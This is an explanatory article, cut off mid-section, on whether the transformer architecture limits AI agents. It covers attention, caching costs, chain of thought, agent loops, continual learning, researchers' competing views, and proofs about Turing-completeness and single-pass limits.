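# Are transformers a bottleneck for AI agents? Training methods, mixture-of-experts, linear attention and latent reasoning

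## What is a transformer, and in what senses could it hold agents back?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text in a stack of layers, each of which lets every piece of the text draw on the pieces before it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all leading AI models now use a version of it. When the engineer and author Sebastian Raschka surveyed the alternatives in *Beyond Standard LLMs* in late 2025, the most capable models that anyone could download were still transformers, as were closed models such as GPT-5.

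Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which act through tools and use the results to keep working towards a goal. People disagree about whether the transformer limits these agents, partly because "limit" can mean several things. A design can fall short in what it can compute at all, what it costs to run, how well it learns in training, or what it can learn once it is in use. Knowing how the network produces a single word helps to tell these apart.

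### From tokens to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the token's embedding, and in the 2017 model of Vaswani and colleagues it had 512 entries. Attention on its own ignores word order, so the model also adds to each embedding a vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates every token's vector twice, first with attention and then with a small feed-forward network.

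Attention moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The entries of these matrices belong to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards. To find out how much one token should draw on another, the layer takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the layer averages the value vectors in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation fits on one line:

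Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Suppose the text is "Time flies fast" and the layer is working on "fast". It compares the query of "fast" with the keys of all three words. If the scaled scores were 2 for "Time", 1 for "flies" and 0 for "fast", the shares would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result would be mostly the value vector of "Time".

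Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its output barely responds to small changes, which would make the gradients too small for effective training. A mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so each prediction can depend only on the tokens before it. Each layer runs several attention operations, or heads, in parallel (eight in the original), because a single head would average together different kinds of information that might be relevant to a token.

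The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector x by one matrix, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix: max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. In the 2017 model, the first matrix widened the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, and the second narrowed it back to 512.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The computation from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

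Recurrent networks, which came before the transformer, had to read text in order because each step needed the previous step's result. A transformer can process all the positions of a known text at once. This made training much faster on parallel hardware, and the 2017 model set a single-model record for English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight processors. Processing positions in parallel also means the network does only a little work in sequence in any one pass, which matters a good deal for agents.

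### What a long text costs

The formula describes full attention, in which the layer compares each token with itself and with every earlier token. A text of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 such pairs, so the work grows in proportion to n². Each head in each layer makes about half a million comparisons for a thousand tokens and about fifty million for ten thousand.

Because of the mask, a new token cannot change the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the system can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In Raschka's example, the model processes the words "Time flies" and caches the keys and values of both words at every layer. When it has chosen "fast" as the next word, only "fast" has to go through the layers. At each layer, the model compares the query for "fast" with the two cached keys and its own key, and adds its key and value to the cache. The cache leaves out queries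 because no later token needs them.

Even with the cache, the model must compare every new query with every stored key, so the attention work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the text, as does the cache's memory use. Raschka calculates that in Qwen3 8B, a small open model with 36 layers, each token adds 144 KiB to the cache, so a text of 32,768 tokens takes up 4.5 GiB. Eight conversations of that length need 36 GiB, because each needs its own cache even though they can share one copy of the model's weights.

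### Why writing things down helps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can follow one another before the next token appears, however hard the problem is. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the chain has at most 11,662 operations at the model's maximum text length, and doubling that length adds 20. The model does far more arithmetic than this in total, but it does much of it in parallel.

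Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result computed in the top layer can reach the lower layers only as a token that the model writes and then reads. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer, passes results back in this way.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that intermediate tokens let a transformer take more steps in sequence. Without them, the network's depth bounds the number of sequential steps, but with T intermediate tokens the bound rises to T. The paper also reports training transformers on tasks that complexity theorists believe to be inherently serial, such as composing a long series of permutations, which means tracking the order of a set of items through many reshufflings. Networks that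 had to answer at once needed very many layers or failed, while those that wrote out the steps needed only a small minimum depth to succeed. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and the experiments add that training can find them, at least on synthetic puzzles with plentiful data.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a 2026 survey, treats fixed depth and fixed output length as separate constraints for this reason. A developer can relax the output-length constraint by letting the model write more.

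### The agent loop

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of another request, possibly after hundreds of tool calls.

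Suppose a user asks such an agent to find out why a booking program shows some appointments on the wrong day, and adds that the format of exported files must not change. The agent's first call lists the project's files, and its second runs the tests, one of which fails. By the tenth call, the agent has traced the failure to a function that converts time zones. At the twentieth, it makes a change that fixes that test but breaks two others. Around the thirtieth, it discovers that the tests are reliable only after it resets the test database. At the fiftieth, all the tests pass, and the agent reports back to the user.

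Almost every step here depends on earlier ones, so a mistake at call ten can ruin the forty calls that follow. When the agent writes code at call forty-five, it still has to follow what the user said about exported files before the first call. The discovery about the test database would save time on the next bug if the agent remembered any of it after finishing this one.

If each call in this example adds 1,000 tokens, the last prompt is 50,000 tokens long. A system that reprocessed the full prompt at every call would process 1,275,000 tokens over the job, while one that reused its cache would process about 50,000. Bolin therefore describes the computation needed to run the model as linear when the cache works and quadratic when it does not. The cache works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so even changing the order of the listed tools can prevent its reuse.

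The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is another limit. When a conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which developers call compaction. Anthropic uses the same technique and warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. The remark about exported files could be lost this way.

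### Four senses of "bottleneck"

Expressive power is what a network could compute with the best possible weights. If a step in the repair needed more sequential operations than a forward pass can perform, and the model couldn't write anything down, no amount of training would enable it to complete that step. Mathematicians can settle such questions with proofs, but a proof that a network can do something doesn't show that any real model does it.

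Full attention gives call forty-five a direct path back to the user's first message, however many tokens lie between them, but that path takes computing time and memory. This resource limit can become a limit on ability when it leads a developer to compact a long history.

A trained model can perform worse than its architecture allows because training didn't find better weights. It can be hard to tell this kind of failure from a limit of the architecture itself. For example, Anthropic's guide reported around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, which developers call context rot. The guide offered two possible explanations. One is that models are less able to capture the n² relationships among n tokens as n grows, and the other is that training data contain more short texts than long ones. If the shortage of long texts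 is the main cause, training on longer examples would fix the problem and a new architecture might not. The guide includes no measurement that would separate the two explanations.

Learning after deployment concerns whether the agent retains its discovery about the test database. A deployed model's weights normally don't change, so anything an agent learns while working is lost unless it is stored outside the weights.

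The usual remedies aim at different senses:

| Remedy | Main target | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better training, including trial and error on tasks with checkable answers | What training finds | The weights, within the same architecture |
| Mixture-of-experts | Cost | A router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so the model uses only part of its weights |
| Linear attention and hybrid models | Cost | A memory of fixed size takes the place of the growing KV cache in all or most layers |
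| Latent reasoning, including looped transformers | Expressive power | Intermediate results stay in the model's internal vectors and need not pass through text |
| Notes and memory files | Learning after deployment | The harness puts lessons from earlier tasks into later prompts |
| Designs that change their own weights while running | Learning after deployment | Experience alters the network itself |

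Improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another. Linear attention, for example, may save money but weaken recall because, as Raschka points out, a memory of fixed size cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry.

### What counts as learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, as opposed to text written by people. They complain that language models mostly work in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next, whereas people and animals live in a single stream of experience that lasts for years. In their account, an agent may adapt by changing its weights or by responding to feedback in its context.

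*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of professional assignments, turns this breadth into a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent keeps outside them (notes, stored skills, records of past attempts), e is the experience available at step n, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. If the weights are frozen, only s changes, and this still counts as learning under the definition if the change is meant to improve later work and preserve useful earlier abilities. Learning from experience is therefore an improvement in an agent's later behaviour that comes from data the agent produced by acting, whether the improvement is stored in the weights or outside them.

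In the booking example, an agent that breaks two tests at call twenty and avoids the same mistake at call thirty-five has learned within the task. This is called in-context learning, and it needs only attention and the record in the agent's context window. The agent loses that record, and the improvement with it, when the session closes. The technology news site VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's description of the problem for projects too long for one window: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

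A lesson lasts across tasks only if the system stores it somewhere that outlives the session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the Claude models a directory of files that they can write in one conversation and read in another. A file could hold the line about resetting the test database. The system also has to bring up the lesson in the right tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns a repair rule from bugs at the edges of a permitted range and then, through a shared memory, receives the same rule in its prompts for bugs about ordering.

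The alternative is to write the lesson into the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares this with keeping experience in the context. Experience in the context is available at the next task without any training, but it takes up limited space and adds computation to every call. Writing it into the weights frees that space, but updates take a lot of computation, and one that helps with some tasks can harm others. The researchers tested both methods with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments, one of them the code repository of a Python library. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without experience from earlier tasks, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. The best method of replaying past attempts in the context,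 with the weights frozen, raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates through reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%.

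## Who thinks the transformer is the obstacle, and who does not?

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that the agent which fixed the booking program will have lost what it learned about the test database by the next morning, unless it saved a note. They disagree about the cause. Some blame the network because it can't store new lessons after training. Others blame its training on text people wrote and exercises a laboratory set. A third group sees no serious problem and expects larger models and better engineering around them to fix the forgetting.

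If the transformer itself is at fault, better training will stop helping past some point, whereas developers can fix a training problem by keeping the transformer and changing what it learns from. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 feature in the news publication Transformer, makes the same distinction and describes how several critics have left large AI companies to build the alternative themselves. Most of the critics below therefore have a company to fund, while some of the best-known defenders work for companies that sell the current kind of model.

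### Blaming the network, or what it predicts

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, said before leaving, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He objects mostly to training models to predict the next token. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a more abstract vector and learns to predict that instead. Given a video of a cup sliding off a table, it should predict that the cup will fall without having to predict every reflection on its surface.

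LeCun wants to use this to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. An agent with a good world model could predict the results of several actions before choosing one. Some early evidence suggests that the idea works for simple physical tasks. A robot running a version of Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

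The networks inside V-JEPA 2 are transformers, so JEPA is not really a rival to the transformer, despite the "architecture" in its name. LeCun mainly changes the training objective. He has separately argued that small errors compound as a model writes one token after another. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion with no plans to generate revenue. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

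If next-token prediction alone produced a sound model of cause and effect, LeCun's case would be much weaker. Small-scale experiments have given mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained a GPT-style network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map that researchers recovered from them was full of nonsensical routes. Neither experiment tested a leading model. A language-model agent that reliably planned long jobs in unfamiliar surroundings would be stronger evidence against LeCun.

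Pathway, a company that develops what it calls post-transformer models, blames the transformer architecture. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, called transformers "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". She sees chain of thought as something developers glue on top of a transformer, and she doesn't think putting every step into words is the best way to reason. The company's own model, BDH, reasons in internal vectors and is meant to maintain its state over long periods. The version discussed there has 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

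Pathway's criticism of transformers could be wrong even if its alternative, BDH, works, and BDH could fail even if the criticism is right. A transformer with frozen weights and a good set of notes might keep improving at a job for months, which would show that the design can handle time. BDH might also lose its advantages when Pathway makes it as large as the leading models, but that would not refute the criticism of transformers.

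Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, doubts that language models can invent anything truly new. Cao compares them to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. Cao argues that a model can only recombine what it has stored, because its architecture and weights are fixed after training. Cao would connect the model to a symbolic system, a graph of explicit concepts that can change after deployment.

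The obvious counterexample would be a concept that a language model produced alone and that specialists couldn't trace to earlier work. It is hard to tell when a concept meets that standard, which also weakens Cao's own evidence. Unreasonable Labs says its platform suggested a 3D-printed lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. But when the Transformer feature's writer and an editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it suggested something that looked similar, and scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades.

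### Blaming how models learn

David Silver led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards it gets. His best-known evidence for this approach is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess without studying any human games and beat Stockfish, the program grandmasters trained against at the time.

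Language models already learn partly by reinforcement. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers give it coding or mathematics problems and reward answers that pass an automatic check. But most of what the model knows still comes from human writing. Silver wants intelligence to come from trial and error from the start. In April 2026, he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up where "the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish".

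This leaves open which network should do the learning, and it could well be a transformer. Silver's bet would look bad if learners without human data never got far beyond games and other settings with fixed rules and a clear score. It would look worse still if models that began with human text kept making discoveries that no human had written down, because the text would then be a useful head start and not a limit.

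Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Silver's doctoral supervisor, is harsher about language models. He thinks they are a "dead end", according to the summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, restates Sutton's case in its strongest form. Language models can't learn on the job, so however large they get, we will need a new architecture that can, and it won't need a separate training phase. In a follow-up essay for the podcast, Patel adds a thought experiment in which a language model trained only on data from 1900 would not be able to come up with relativity.

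Patel's version goes directly from a complaint about learning to a demand for a new architecture. This follows only if nothing developers could add to a transformer would let it learn on the job. Someone who accepts the complaint could still reject that premise and work on notes or on updating the weights instead. Sutton, who has since co-founded the company Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, dislikes the term "continual learning", which usually means gaining lasting skills from new experience without losing old ones. "It's just learning," Sutton told Sequoia Capital in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

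Patel's own position is less sweeping. In a June 2025 post, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Patel hosts a podcast and isn't selling a rival design. The forecast would be wrong if there were soon an agent that could join a company, get steadily better at its particular job over several months as a new employee does, and keep its older skills without help from the laboratory. If that agent were a transformer, it would also refute the argument that Patel attributes to Sutton.

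Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning when he appeared on the podcast a few months later. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His claim is about where the next gains will come from, and he does not identify a faulty component. Continued large gains from scale without important new ideas would be evidence against his claim. Transformer's feature finds little hard evidence so far that scaling is about to stop working.

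Jerry Tworek has changed sides in this debate. Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and, according to The Decoder, worked on the project that became o1, the company's first reasoning model. In 2024 Tworek still thought that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last piece missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that it might bring AGI in 2025. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models.

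The founders explained the change of mind in an interview that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarised in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Tworek argues that the laboratory is doing the learning, not the model. The laboratory decides which abilities it wants, builds training tasks for them and then tests the model on similar tasks, and scores go up. But users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that the training never covered, and when the model fails, the laboratory has to collect the failures and train it again.

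Tworek thinks neither keeping experience in the context nor updating the weights is enough in its present form. More reinforcement learning won't be enough either, in Tworek's view, because it relies on huge numbers of parallel attempts at similar tasks. People learn to kick a ball somewhat like that, but they learn mathematics by reading a definition, comparing it with others and thinking about it until it makes sense. Tworek therefore wants to build the rule for learning into the architecture.

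That puts Tworek partly in the other camp. Anil adds a purely architectural complaint, that a forward pass has limited depth, and regards chain of thought as an inefficient workaround for that limit. But neither founder thinks the next design has to abandon the transformer. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that their company promises architectures that scale better than transformers. By August 2026 the company was seeking up to $500 million, according to Axios (2026).

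In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Tworek says current models have no good way to update their beliefs after a failure. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he says. This claim is easy to check, because agents that regularly worked out why they were stuck and recovered without human help would contradict it, at least within a single task. The larger claim about reinforcement learning would be wrong if training on checkable tasks also made models dependable on vague, unfamiliar work, without further training in the lab.

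### Expecting the present approach to be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, went further and predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Few predictions in this debate have a deadline, as Douglas's does, but whether his proves correct will depend heavily on what counts as "satisfying".

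Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a demanding standard in Transformer's January article. To learn as people do, a system would have to gather its own training data from whatever it experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn new material without overwriting the old. Douglas was wrong by that standard if nothing comes close to it by the end of 2026, but could fairly claim to have been right by a looser one if agents by then keep useful notes and get better at their work. Amodei's statement has no date, so only several years of failed attempts would count against it.

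Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks continual learning attracts researchers because it is an appealing puzzle, "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe". He expects that developers who just keep scaling their systems will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". This strong prediction would be wrong if models and their contexts kept growing but an agent with complete records of its work was still no better at a job on its hundredth day than on its second.

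The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says language models could transform society even if they never learned continually and stayed at about their current level. This is a different point from Lambert's, though the two are easy to confuse. It is about the models' effects, so someone could accept it and still agree with Tworek about what the models lack. The evidence against it would have to be economic, namely that employers tried agents widely and gave up on them because the agents could not retain what they learned.

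### Betting on both

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says in Y Combinator's April 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis* that continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory are still unsolved, and that AGI will need all of them. He thinks existing techniques might get there with incremental improvements, or there might be "one or two big ideas left", and he puts the odds at "about 50-50".

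A missing idea could be an addition to the transformer, a replacement for it or a new way of training it, so Hassabis's estimate is not a 50% chance that the transformer is a dead end. Asked about large-scale pretraining, training on human feedback and chain of thought, he was pretty sure that all of these would be part of the final system. His own example of a missing idea is memory. Developers push everything into the context window, including things that are unimportant or wrong, and a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. Even with an enormous window, the model has to find the part that matters for the decision at hand. Hassabis told Big Technology that it would be better to store only what is important, as the brain does.

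Hassabis also suggests testing creativity by giving a system a loose description of a game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, and seeing whether it can invent one as good as Go. He thinks today's systems can't, but allows that a sufficiently creative person using them might succeed, in which case nothing was missing from the models. His 50-50 estimate is hard to refute with any single result. But he would have reason to move towards Amodei's view if ordinary improvements steadily shortened the list of unsolved problems, and towards the critics' view if the list stayed the same through several generations of larger models.

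Some of the transformer's inventors also treat the question as open. Two of them, Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, debated the architecture's future in San Francisco in May 2026 with Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Adrian Kosowski of Pathway, whose companies both develop alternatives. The following month OpenAI hired a third, Noam Shazeer, who had been co-leading Gemini at Google. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* describes his new job as lead for architecture research.

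Transformer's feature takes Shazeer's move to OpenAI as a sign that the design is less certain to last. That may be reading too much into the move. Shazeer's public statement, which Moyo (2026) quotes in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, praises old and new colleagues and doesn't mention architecture. According to 龙's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, a Chinese report that draws on the technology outlet The Information, Shazeer will work on both new architectures and the further development of the transformer at OpenAI.

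## Does Turing-completeness show that transformers have no architectural limit?

Rohan Anil's complaint that a forward pass has limited depth is about what the network can compute, so mathematicians can test it by proof. Since 2019 they have published a series of proofs that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer could, given unlimited time and memory. Other proofs, which rest on widely accepted conjectures, show that a transformer can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps if it has to answer in one forward pass, without writing anything first. These results don't conflict, because the Turing-completeness proofs assume that the transformer can write any amount of text before it answers.

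### What the theorems say

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of states. Each cell holds one symbol. A fixed table of rules, δ, covers every combination of state and symbol:

δ(state, symbol) = (new state, symbol to write, direction to move)

The machine follows the table until it reaches a halting state. To check whether a string has an even number of 1s, it needs only two working states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, moves right one cell at a time, switches state whenever it reads a 1, and halts at the first blank cell. For harder problems, the machine needs a bigger table and uses the tape to store intermediate results.

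Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, call a class of systems Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some member of the class computes it too. Each member must therefore handle inputs of unlimited length. No real transformer does, so every proof that transformers are Turing-complete has to assume away some practical limit, and the proofs differ mainly in which limit that is.

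Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló gave an early proof in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). They set the weights by hand. One matrix is the Turing machine's rule table, with a row for every combination of state and symbol and a single 1 in each row to mark the machine's next move. The network writes out the computation step by step and uses attention to compute the head's position from the earlier steps.

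Locating the Turing machine's head requires numerical precision. In several of these constructions, a layer averages all the moves so far, counting a step right as +1 and a step left as −1, which gives the head's position divided by the number of steps. After a million steps, the averages for two neighbouring cells differ by only one millionth, and telling them apart takes about 20 bits. After a billion steps, it takes about 30. The 2021 version of the proof by Pérez and colleagues therefore needs precision that grows as log t(n), where t(n) is the number of steps the machine takes on an input of length n.

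In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) adapted the idea to the kind of transformer that language models use, but kept the growing precision. Li and colleagues held the precision constant and let each token's vector grow instead. In all these proofs, a longer input needs a bigger model. Li and Wang (2025) removed this requirement in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. For any Turing machine, they construct a transformer with a fixed number of weights, each stored at a fixed precision, that simulates the machine on inputs of any length, provided the context window is large enough.

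### The context window as a queue

Li and Wang work with a Post machine, a model of computation from 1936 that has a finite set of states and a queue in place of a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, looks up that symbol and its current state in a rule table, changes state and adds a symbol at the back. A language model with a full context window works in much the same way, dropping the oldest token each time it adds a new one at the end.

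In the construction, each token is a pair of a symbol and a state, and the transformer has one layer with one attention head. The next token depends on the symbol in the oldest token in the window and the state in the newest. Hand-set position signals give the oldest token an attention score of 2, the newest 1 and all the others 0. Li and Wang use hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest score, so the head copies the symbol from the oldest token. The newest token's vector already contains the state. The feed-forward network then implements the rule table by mapping the symbol and the state to the next token.

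In this example, the machine checks whether the string 1101 has an even number of 1s, using a window of five tokens. E, O and H stand for the states Even, Odd and halt, so 1E means the symbol 1 with the state Even. The input is 1E 1E 0E 1E, and the transformer first adds a blank, #E, to fill the window. Reading a 1 switches the state between E and O, reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, and in both cases the machine adds a blank at the back. When it reads a blank, it has been through the whole input, so it halts and writes 1 if the number of 1s is even or 0 if it is odd.

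| Step | Window, oldest token first | Symbol read | State | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1E 1E 0E 1E #E | 1 | E | #O |
| 2 | 1E 0E 1E #E #O | 1 | O | #E |
| 3 | 0E 1E #E #O #E | 0 | E | #E |
| 4 | 1E #E #O #E #E | 1 | E | #O |
| 5 | #E #O #E #E #O | # | O | 0H |

The answer is 0, because 1101 contains three 1s. Each forward pass makes one small change to the state and writes the result where the next pass can read it, so no single pass has to count the 1s.

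In this example, the queue only holds input that the machine hasn't read yet. For harder problems, the machine writes symbols at the back of the queue and reads them when they reach the front, so the queue can hold a Turing machine's tape as a loop. But a queue moves in only one direction, so when the Turing machine's head moves one cell to the left, the Post machine may have to send the whole tape through the queue.

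The construction gives half of a neat equation, which holds whenever s(n) is at least n:

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a transformer of constant size can solve with a window proportional to s(n). The right side is the set that a Turing machine can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n). The Post machine shows that the transformer can do whatever the Turing machine can. Conversely, a Turing machine can keep the last s(n) tokens on its tape and calculate the transformer's next token from them using a similar amount of space.

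The equation limits memory but not time. A machine that counts in binary from 0 to 2⁴⁰ takes over a trillion steps but needs only 41 cells for the number. Earlier proofs required a window long enough to hold the whole record of the computation, while Li and Wang's requires one proportional to the number of cells. The transformer still has to write all the tokens, but most of them don't have to stay in the window.

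Li and Wang also apply the theorem to a universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's rule table from its tape and follows it. This yields a single transformer with fixed weights that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program.

### Closer to real transformers

Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight, rather than hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax. Softmax makes it easy to count tokens but hard to pick out one exact position, so the proof simulates a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. This is enough when the order of the letters doesn't matter. Counting alone fails for arbitrary strings, even palindromes, so the proof for those also needs relative position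 encodings, which indicate where one token stands relative to another.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a form of length generalisation, where a model trained on short examples gets longer ones right. Under an idealised training procedure that favours simple networks, the learned transformer is correct at every length once the training examples are long enough. But the simulation is extremely slow. According to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the number of written tokens grows exponentially with the number of machine steps.

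The queue construction is slow too, since it can need about s(n) tokens for each step of the Turing machine. Li and Wang's follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), replaces the single queue with several queues of geometrically increasing length. Symbols near the head stay in short queues, which cycle quickly, and symbols move into or out of the long queues only occasionally. The number of tokens per machine step falls to the order of s(n)^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. With k = 2 and K = 6,000, a plausible figure for a large model, the exponent is 0.002. For a memory of a million cells, the factor drops from 1,000,000 to about 1.03, ignoring constants. Each token attends only to a few others at fixed distances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens back, so universal computation does not require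 full attention.

The other unrealistic assumption was precision, since real models usually round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. Brösamle and Eckstein construct softmax transformers that tolerate such rounding, although depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the computation's length. They estimate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. In a second version, the transformer periodically writes a summary of the machine's tape and state and continues from that summary alone. The context then needs to be only as long as the machine's memory requires, as in Li and Wang's equation, and the number of tokens written stays proportional to the number of machine steps.

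### What one forward pass cannot do

None of these results applies to a transformer that has to answer immediately. Theorists describe what such a transformer can do by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from its input to its output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input length n grows, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial such as n³. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough.

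Checking for an even number of 1s is in TC⁰. For a four-bit string, set up four threshold gates side by side, where Tₖ outputs 1 if the string contains at least k 1s. The count is odd exactly when

(T₁ and not T₂) or (T₃ and not T₄)

For 1101, the first three gates output 1 and T₄ outputs 0, so the second bracket is true and the count is odd. A thousand-bit string needs a thousand threshold gates, but the circuit's depth stays the same because they all work at the same time.

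A forward pass has a similar structure, because it has a fixed number of layers and fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute the sums and divisions in attention's weighted averages. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper summarises their earlier proof that a transformer with no intermediate tokens and about log n bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.

The cups are harder than the 1s because the order of the swaps matters. Tracking five objects through a series of permutations is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, so if TC⁰ contained it, the two classes would be the same. Most theorists doubt that, but nobody has disproved it. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives evaluating a long nested formula of trues and falses as another example. Theorists also believe that TC⁰ excludes solving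 systems of linear equations and finding out whether the one-way links in a network lead from one point to another. An agent would run into this limit if it had to say, without writing anything down, which of five files holds the current settings after a long series of renames.

### How writing and extra layers lift the limit

Chain of thought lifts the limit by feeding results back into the network, and Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much power a given number of written tokens adds. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens on an input of length n, then

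TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

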